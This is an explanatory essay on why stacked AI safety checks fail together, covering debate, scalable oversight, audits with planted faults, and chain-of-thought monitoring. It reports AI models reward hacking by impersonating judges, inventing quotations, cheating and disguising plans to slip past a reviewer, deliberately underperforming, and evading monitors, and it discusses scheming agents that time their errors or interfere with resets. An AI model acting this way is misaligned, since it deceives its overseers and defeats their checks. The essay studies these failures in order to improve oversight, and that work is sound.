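Now suppose that 5 per cent of each check's misses have a cause that makes all the other checks miss as well. This cause alone lets through 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, of misaligned models. That is about 5,000 times as many as would get through if the checks were independent.

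| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if 5 per cent of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| 3 | 0.1 per cent | 0.59 per cent |
| 6 | 0.0001 per cent | 0.50 per cent |

When some misses share a cause, the fourth, fifth and sixth checks add almost nothing. Finding that cause and making it rarer would help much more. If only 1 per cent of misses shared a cause, the joint miss rate of the six checks would fall to about 0.1 per cent, which adding checks alone could not achieve.

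These figures are only illustrations, and Bowman gives none of his own, but common causes of failure are easy to find. He writes that several of his methods work better when a model's written reasoning can be inspected. Those methods would all become less effective at the same time if models stopped reasoning in readable text. At PocketOS, both sets of written rules depended on the agent following instructions, so they were close to being a single safeguard.

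Bowman also proposes looking for such overlaps by having a team of researchers who know all the checks train a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. If they succeed, the developer learns that the checks are inadequate and probably how to improve them. If they fail, Bowman counts this as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. The exercise is still better than multiplying separate miss rates, because it tests the checks in combination.

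### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers have tried a scheme much like von Neumann's, called N-version programming. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a vote on their outputs. This should work well if different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do.

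Knight and Leveson had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

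The programs were very reliable. Six of them never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, but they did so on 1,255. Four or more programs failed together on 361 tests, though with independent failures this would almost certainly never have happened. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one of the California programs failed on every one of those tests.

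The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody.

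Voting would still have been worthwhile. The published counts imply that in a group of three programs picked at random, two or more would fail together on about 37 tests in a million. That is one-nineteenth of the failure rate of a single program, but 34 times the rate expected if programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may work, but that nobody should calculate its reliability by assuming independence.

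The experiment used student programs of at most about 1,000 lines, all written for one problem. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a 1991 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, reports that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

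The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than programs written by 27 different students. If a developer uses one language model to run several of the checks on another, those checks may also share mistakes.

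### Safeguards that add risk

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear safety, has argued that redundancy can make a system less safe. In one of his examples, an extra guard at a nuclear site may stop a thief, but may also steal from the site himself. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, a site with 100 guards has nearly a 10 per cent chance of employing at least one corrupt guard. Guards may also become less careful when they expect others to notice any problem, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

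Each of these effects could occur with AI. A monitor that reads everything an agent does is another AI system with access to the same secrets. An engineer who knows there are five other checks may spend less time on the sixth. A company with many safeguards may also give its agent powers it would otherwise have withheld.

Sagan's argument is strongest for safeguards that have power of their own, such as armed guards or AI monitors with broad access. It is much weaker for a backup stored in another building, because the backup adds hardly any new ways to cause harm.

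### Retraining until the checks pass

Under Bowman's plan, a developer whose model fails the checks retrains it and repeats the checks. How strongly an eventual pass indicates that the model is aligned depends on how often training produces a misaligned model.

Suppose the checks together miss 1 per cent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If 20 per cent of training attempts produce misaligned models, 10,000 attempts will produce 2,000 of them, of which 20 pass. All 8,000 aligned models also pass. A model that passes is therefore misaligned with probability 20/8,020, or about 0.25 per cent.

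If 99 per cent of 10,000 attempts go wrong, 99 of the 9,900 misaligned models pass the checks, along with all 100 aligned ones. The chance that a passing model is misaligned is then 99/199, or about 50 per cent, even though the checks are as good as before.

| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
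| 20 per cent | 1.2 | 0.25 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 8 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 50 | 50 per cent |

A developer doesn't know in advance which row applies, but the number of failed attempts is a clue. A developer whose first or second model passes has some reason for confidence, while one who needed 50 attempts should suspect that the last one passed by luck. Bowman's instruction to change the plan after repeated failures is therefore essential, and it would be stronger if he said how many failures are too many.

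The table assumes that every attempt starts fresh and that the checks stay equally good. In practice, developers use a check's findings to change the training, which may remove the misalignment or only the signs that the check can detect. The check gives the same result either way. If repeated rounds raised the miss rate from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that a passing model is misaligned would rise from 0.25 to 2.4 per cent in the top row and from 50 to 91 per cent in the bottom row.

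Bowman names this selection pressure as one of the plan's main limits. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all his checks could plausibly go through the loop thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three checks and bad luck, he says, a handful of rounds could ruin them. He doesn't derive these numbers and accepts that it would be hard to be very confident about them. He recommends treating the cause of a problem instead of masking its first symptoms, and adding new checks late in the process. Developers could also keep one check out of the loop, but retraining a model because it failed that check would bring the check into the loop.

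False alarms make the problem worse. If each of six independent checks wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned models, about 26 per cent of aligned models will fail at least one check. Developers would then retrain many good models and put further pressure on the checks for no benefit. If they ignore weak warnings instead, they will miss more misaligned models. Bowman expects many warnings to be ambiguous, because tests of behaviour can't sharply distinguish a mistake from an intentional pattern.

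### How rare failures have to be

Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on how many decisions a system makes and what happens when one goes wrong. An AI system that makes a billion decisions over its lifetime and gets one in a million wrong will make about 1,000 mistakes. If each mistake is a payment that someone notices and the bank can refund, the bank can probably tolerate them.

If a single mistake could cause an irreversible disaster, the same error rate would make the disaster almost certain. To keep the lifetime risk to 1 per cent, the probability *p* of failure per decision has to satisfy

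1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≤ 0.01,

which gives a *p* of about one in 10¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. In Barak's terms, the bank needs six nines and the system that could cause a disaster needs eleven.

Engineers can gain a lot by making failures repairable. A separate backup would not have made PocketOS's agent less likely to delete the database, but it would have turned a disaster into a short interruption. The company could then have tolerated a much higher error rate.

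Some industries set requirements close to these extremes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for critical equipment on civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

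### The limits of testing

As with the self-driving car's three million miles, a system that passes *n* tests without a failure probably has a failure rate below 3/*n*. To support a rate of one in a hundred billion, testers would need about 300 billion decisions without a failure, which is 300 times as many as the system will make in its lifetime. The ratio is the same whether a system makes a thousand decisions or a trillion, so testing for a single lifetime can't show that the lifetime risk is as low as 1 per cent.

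Butler and Finelli did the equivalent calculation for aircraft. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

Finding and fixing faults is more efficient than waiting for a perfect record, but it has diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This fits Hoare's guess that the bugs left in a mature program rarely cause trouble.

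A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time. This is a serious problem for the bumpers plan, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the original fault. Good test results for the old model are then only weak evidence about the new one.

The argument that redundancy can get around these limits depends on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that each fail once in a million runs, a rate that testers can measure. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. With one run per second, the chance of a joint failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent.

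Testers can't determine which figure is right without looking for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they were already unable to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, about 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. A test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failures, and testers might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

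More moderate claims are testable. To show that six checks together miss no more than one misaligned model in a million, a developer would have to try them on three million misaligned models and catch every one. To show that they miss no more than 0.5 per cent, the developer would have to catch every one of about 600. A developer might be able to run the smaller test with deliberately misaligned models, although models that become misaligned by accident may be harder to detect.

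### What a proof adds

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message of their original article still held nearly two decades later. With faster computers, engineers could simulate far more tests, but they then had to worry more about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct.

They also proposed a better way to use proofs. They argue that good engineering practice and formal proofs are evidence that a system has no faults, rather than direct evidence that it fails less than once in some number of hours. This evidence gives the system a "probability of perfection".

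The probability that a safeguard is perfect is especially useful when a failure would be irreversible, because it does not shrink as the system makes more decisions. If engineers have good grounds to be 99.9 per cent confident that a gatekeeper is perfect, the risk that it ever fails is at most 0.1 per cent, whether it checks a thousand actions or a trillion. Testing alone would take about 3,000 failure-free lifetimes to support the same claim.

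The 99.9 per cent figure is hard to justify. A perfect gatekeeper needs a correct specification and a sound world model as well as a valid proof. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Fonseca's team found 16 bugs in three verified systems, which suggests that 99.9 per cent would often be too optimistic, although the systems were research prototypes.

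Proof and testing can also work together. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby have studied pairs of safeguards in which one is complex and the other is simple enough that it may have no faults. Suppose an AI monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000, and a verified gatekeeper has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. The chance that both let a given dangerous command through is then at most one in 10 million.

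The multiplication is valid here, although it wasn't for Knight and Leveson's programs, which tended to fail on the same difficult cases. A gatekeeper either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the command, so a fault can't be more likely on the commands that the monitor finds difficult. The gain is smaller over a long period, since a faulty gatekeeper stays faulty and the monitor will eventually miss something. The lifetime risk can therefore rise towards one in 1,000, the chance that the gatekeeper is faulty, but not above it.

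### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute, combines a mathematical limit on errors with an argument that the remaining errors are tolerable. It concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing one to two weeks' worth of human work. It then sends back a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

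The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about a question, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the systems based on that decision. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge has to settle only one small point, without going through every argument. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence of which moves are best, even though it follows only one of countless possible sequences.

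The safety case makes four claims, each of which needs further support.

| Claim | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate almost as well as possible | Evidence that the system isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would win, so that training can't reinforce them |
| A system that debates this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases | A proof about the debate rules, and human judgements without large systematic errors |
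| The error rate stays below a limit, *ε*, while the system is in use | Debates about its answers and actions, with frequent retraining |
| The system can't cause a disaster at that error rate | A thorough study of what a hostile system could do with its few errors |

The proof for the second claim would show that debate gives nearly the same answers as an impossibly long process in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. To conclude that the system's answers are true, people would still have to argue that this longer process finds the truth. As with a world model, the proof would reduce a large question to a smaller one that can't be answered mathematically.

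An especially difficult obstacle is an argument with a flaw that neither debater has enough computing power to find. In older forms of debate, a dishonest system could win with such arguments. Buhl and colleagues are optimistic that a newer form avoids this, but it works only if small changes in the probabilities the debaters assign don't alter the final answer. Otherwise it gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

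For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as a hostile system could make it do, and then ask how many bad actions, *Z*, it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and *ε* is 0.1 per cent, so it makes one error on average. If *Z* is ten and the errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in a run is about one in ten million.

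A scheming agent, however, would choose when to make its errors. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and commit ten errors in the tenth, keeping the same average but creating a 10 per cent chance of sabotage. For the safety case to work, the limit must therefore hold within each run, not only on average. Buhl and colleagues try to ensure this by retraining the agent as it works and by having a separately trained version debate the finished paper several times. The resets are meant to stop the agent from preparing sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that different runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying system.

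Buhl and colleagues write that their argument is "not that strong with current techniques", and experiments on debate have had mixed results so far. Even if all the gaps were filled, the argument would apply only where a disaster takes many errors. In the example, if one bad action were enough, the chance of sabotage would be about 63 per cent per run. They expect that one bad action will be enough for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

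They hope that less dangerous systems can first do the research needed to make those later systems safe. This is reasonable, but it makes the assumption of low stakes harder to defend. A false result in a research paper can be corrected if someone finds it in time. But if developers rely on that result to control a much more powerful system, they may discover the failure too late to repair it.

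## Experiments on imperfect oversight of AI models

A safety case based on debate works only if a weaker judge usually reaches the right verdict about stronger debaters. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, in which weaker people or AI systems judge the work of more capable ones. Experimenters can test these methods on questions whose answers they already know, or on models in which they have planted a fault.

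### Rating overseers like chess players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues, including Tegmark, who advocates provable safety, studied how an overseer's chances of success change as its opponent becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to fool or evade it.

| Game | What the opponent does | What the overseer does | Overseer's calculated success at a 400-point gap |
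|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminates the other players | Discusses and votes, as one of five villagers, on whom to expel | 13.5 per cent |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer against another debater | Judges which answer is right | 51.7 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malfunction in a program that still passes its tests | Inspects the program | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | Plays an AI system trying to escape from a company | Plays the company's monitor | 9.4 per cent |

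The points are Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each model got two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They fitted lines showing how a model's rating in each game rises with its general rating. The gap in the table is a gap in general ability.

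In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from extra capability than overseers did, mostly because more capable opponents wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those written by less capable models.

The percentages in the table are much less certain than they look. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart, and the percentages come from extrapolating the fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest opponents did not do much better than 50 per cent against the weakest overseers. Debate appears to be the safest game, but a judge can be right half the time by guessing, while random play almost never wins the other three games.

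The figures also assume that the developer uses the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Suppose that overseers win a game 91 per cent of the time against an opponent of equal general ability, that the final opponent is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that game ratings rise point for point with general ability. Direct oversight then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and all four succeed 33 per cent of the time. With eight steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 27 per cent, because there are more steps that could fail. If the game favours neither side, adding steps only lowers the chance of success.

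Every link of a chain therefore has to hold, whereas one alarm is enough in a set of audits like Bowman's. The calculation treats the links as independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors could build up from one link to the next.

Repeating the process adds to the risk. If each round of oversight had a 10 per cent chance of failing irreversibly, and a developer ran a round every six months, the chance that it had kept control would fall to half in a little over three years. Nobody knows the real failure rate. The experiments used models that researchers had told to deceive, and talking about an escape in a role-playing game is much easier than carrying one out.

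### When a debate helps the judge

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found much weaker benefits on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the benefit in the first study may have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which doesn't help a judge who already has all the evidence but can't assess it.

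*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps in the harder case. A strong model solved a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, and a copy of it, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions that the solver defended without a critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

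| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

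In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. This resembles Sagan's worry about guards who count on one another. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave almost all the benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

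The judges in that study were all AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, one arguing for a true claim and the other for a false one. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a separate group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

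The improvement, from 38 to 53 people correct out of 92, is statistically significant, but guessing could easily produce the final figure. Because the group started below 50 per cent, a debate that merely made people unsure would also have raised its accuracy. A second group, which read debates before discussing them, went from 52 to 63 per cent. That rise was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although 63 per cent is well above what guessing would give. Debate probably helps people on questions like these, but over a third of their verdicts were still wrong.

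Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. The mix of judges mattered more. When the seven judges were different models with different assigned backgrounds, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. When they were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. In the panels of copies, 16.5 per cent of judges who held the right answer against the majority gave it up, while only 8.6 per cent of those who held the wrong answer against the majority corrected it. Multiplying the separate error rates of safeguards is most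 misleading when the safeguards are copies of one model.

A format other than debate may work better for very weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two stronger models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3 per cent with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

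### Training models through debate

In the studies so far, the debaters did not learn from the judge's decisions. A safety case like that of Buhl and colleagues needs debate to work as a training method. This is harder because training strengthens whatever persuades the judge, including tricks. Learning such tricks instead of the intended task is called reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge decides what to reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

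Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or another participant. It was doing this about 90 per cent of the time before training was a third complete. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed at its peak, which matters more than the small gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

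This success required a limit on the length of the critic's arguments, and Kenton and colleagues tested limits of up to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing more and more, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained with current methods will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway, since only attacks earned a reward. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply partly offset the damage.

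In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues found that training raised the solver's accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the other team's problems were too easy for its model, which the team had to weaken artificially. Debate training can therefore work, but its success depends on details that a developer would have to get right without an answer key. Both experiments used mathematics, where the correct answer doesn't depend on what anyone argues. On a question of policy or research strategy, a judge may find it much harder to tell a good argument from one that is merely persuasive.

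### Searching for a planted fault

In 2025 Anthropic tested audits like Bowman's with an auditing game. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective involving reward hacking, then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. This was encouraging, but the game involved only one model and four teams, and the same people cannot repeat it once they know the answer.

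Researchers can restart an AI investigator from scratch as often as they like. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and cheating on impossible programming tests. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues also used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

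The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, which used a second AI system to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped on some of the easier models but were less useful overall.

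Some tools made the investigator worse. One altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but models then reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads, so its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Another tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through staged conversations. With these, the investigator found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a model's concern for animals in only 37, down from 60, because it explored less on its own. An auditor would do better to run the two methods separately and compare the findings than to give everything to one investigator.

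These success rates probably overstate how well the investigator would do in real audits. A developer given ten guesses, at least nine of them wrong, would still have to find out which, if any, was right. Every model in the benchmark also had something to find, so the results don't show how often the investigator would flag a sound model. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better.

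### AI researchers that fix known faults

Once a fault is found in Bowman's loop, the developer must train it away. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents did this job. The ten faults they targeted included deception, flattery of the user's beliefs, made-up claims and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours to improve the model's scores on three to five safety tests at once. A separate program did the scoring and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

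On all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, which had played no part in choosing the methods, and found less of the targeted behaviour in almost every case. When the agents worked against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. These results are some of the first direct evidence on how much retraining against a set of checks weakens them. They support Bowman's view that a few checks quickly become unreliable and a varied set lasts longer, though the agents scored only about 150 methods per failure, far short of the thousands of rounds he considers possible.

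Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the participants earned $150.

The agents scored higher than the people, but Chen and colleagues caution against treating the comparison as direct. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from each result. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The fairest conclusion is that agents can cheaply search through many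 plausible fixes once people have built good tests.

Another trial was closer to Bowman's setting. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The method also cannot work on a failure that nobody has a test for.

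A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Most often an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed proposals. No cheating attempt produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a winner. However, the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and the monitor worked partly from the agents' own written reasoning.

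### Written reasoning that reveals less

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may find a plan to cheat before the cheating shows in the model's behavior. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others called this safeguard valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

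In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. It also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

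These tests mainly show what Astra can do when told to hide, not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

A drop in flags is harder to interpret when monitoring has become less effective. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of one model's misbehaviour and raises 80 flags, so the model misbehaved 100 times. If the next model gets 40 flags and the monitor is as good as before, misbehaviour has halved to 50 cases. But if the monitor now catches only half of the misbehaviour, the new model misbehaved 80 times, and most of the apparent improvement came from the monitor getting worse. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has other evidence that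 Astra behaves better. But when a model is better at concealing its reasoning, a clean record of that reasoning is weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

Less candid reasoning would also weaken safeguards that look separate, including the cheating monitor used by Chen and colleagues and several of Bowman's audits. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. A commentator, in *Astra is hard to monitor*, thinks that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job developers now give it.

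According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a "looped" design that can do more of its computation internally before producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about a trend towards models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

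### Faults that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, researchers created the fault they were looking for. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive, Carro and colleagues assigned debaters a false claim, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained the unwanted behaviour into their models. Creating the fault lets researchers count successes, but faults that arise unplanned in ordinary training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training like theirs changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal representations. A fault that develops throughout training could be spread much more widely.

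A fault is also easier to find when auditors know there is one. The four teams in Anthropic's game were looking for a hidden objective, and Chen and colleagues chose failures for which good tests already existed. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and the most dangerous fault may be one that no test covers.

Planted faults may be harder to detect than accidental ones in one respect, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault may not have learned to hide it. The investigator's average success across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how they were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group future frontier models will resemble more closely, and they recommend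 testing audit methods on many kinds of model before trusting them.

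## How human institutions work with unreliable people

Nobody has a reliable test for hidden motives in people either. A bank can check a new cashier's references but can't prove that she will never steal, so it counts the till every evening and requires a second signature for large withdrawals. Banks stay in business even though some cashiers still steal. Supporters of robust-enough safety argue that if rules, monitoring, divided power and correction can get acceptable results from people whom nobody fully understands, similar arrangements could get acceptable results from AI systems.

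### Doing without angels

James Madison made the classic version of this argument in *The Federalist 51* (1788), written to persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed American constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Officials aren't angels either, so a government has to control itself as well as the people it governs. Madison considered elections the main control, but thought experience had shown that a government needs others too.

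Madison's other controls rely on self-interest. A president who wants to keep his powers will resist a legislature that tries to take them, whether or not he cares about liberty. For this to work, the branches must not depend on each other. Members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and no control over their pay. Madison thought that if the legislature controlled judges' pay, their independence in other respects would be in name only. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, partly because a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed her.

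Madison also wanted each defence to match the danger it faced. The legislature was the strongest branch, so he favoured splitting it into two houses with different methods of election. He was wary of giving the president an absolute veto, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. He expected a large country to be safer than a small one, because its many competing interests and religious sects would rarely unite into a majority that oppressed everyone else. Engineers who worry about common-cause failure similarly want safeguards that seldom all fail together.

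Madison's essay defends a design and provides little evidence about how well it works. The design assumes that no branch is so much more capable than the others that they cannot resist it effectively, and this assumption may not hold for advanced AI.

### Rules with gaps in them

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak applies this way of thinking to AI. He observes that Americans govern themselves through a constitution, laws and regulations that fill hundreds of thousands of pages, rather than by deriving decisions from a few principles, and that courts settle the contradictions. He wants AI systems to follow their specifications exactly where these are clear, and elsewhere to follow the spirit of the specification in a way that a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable.

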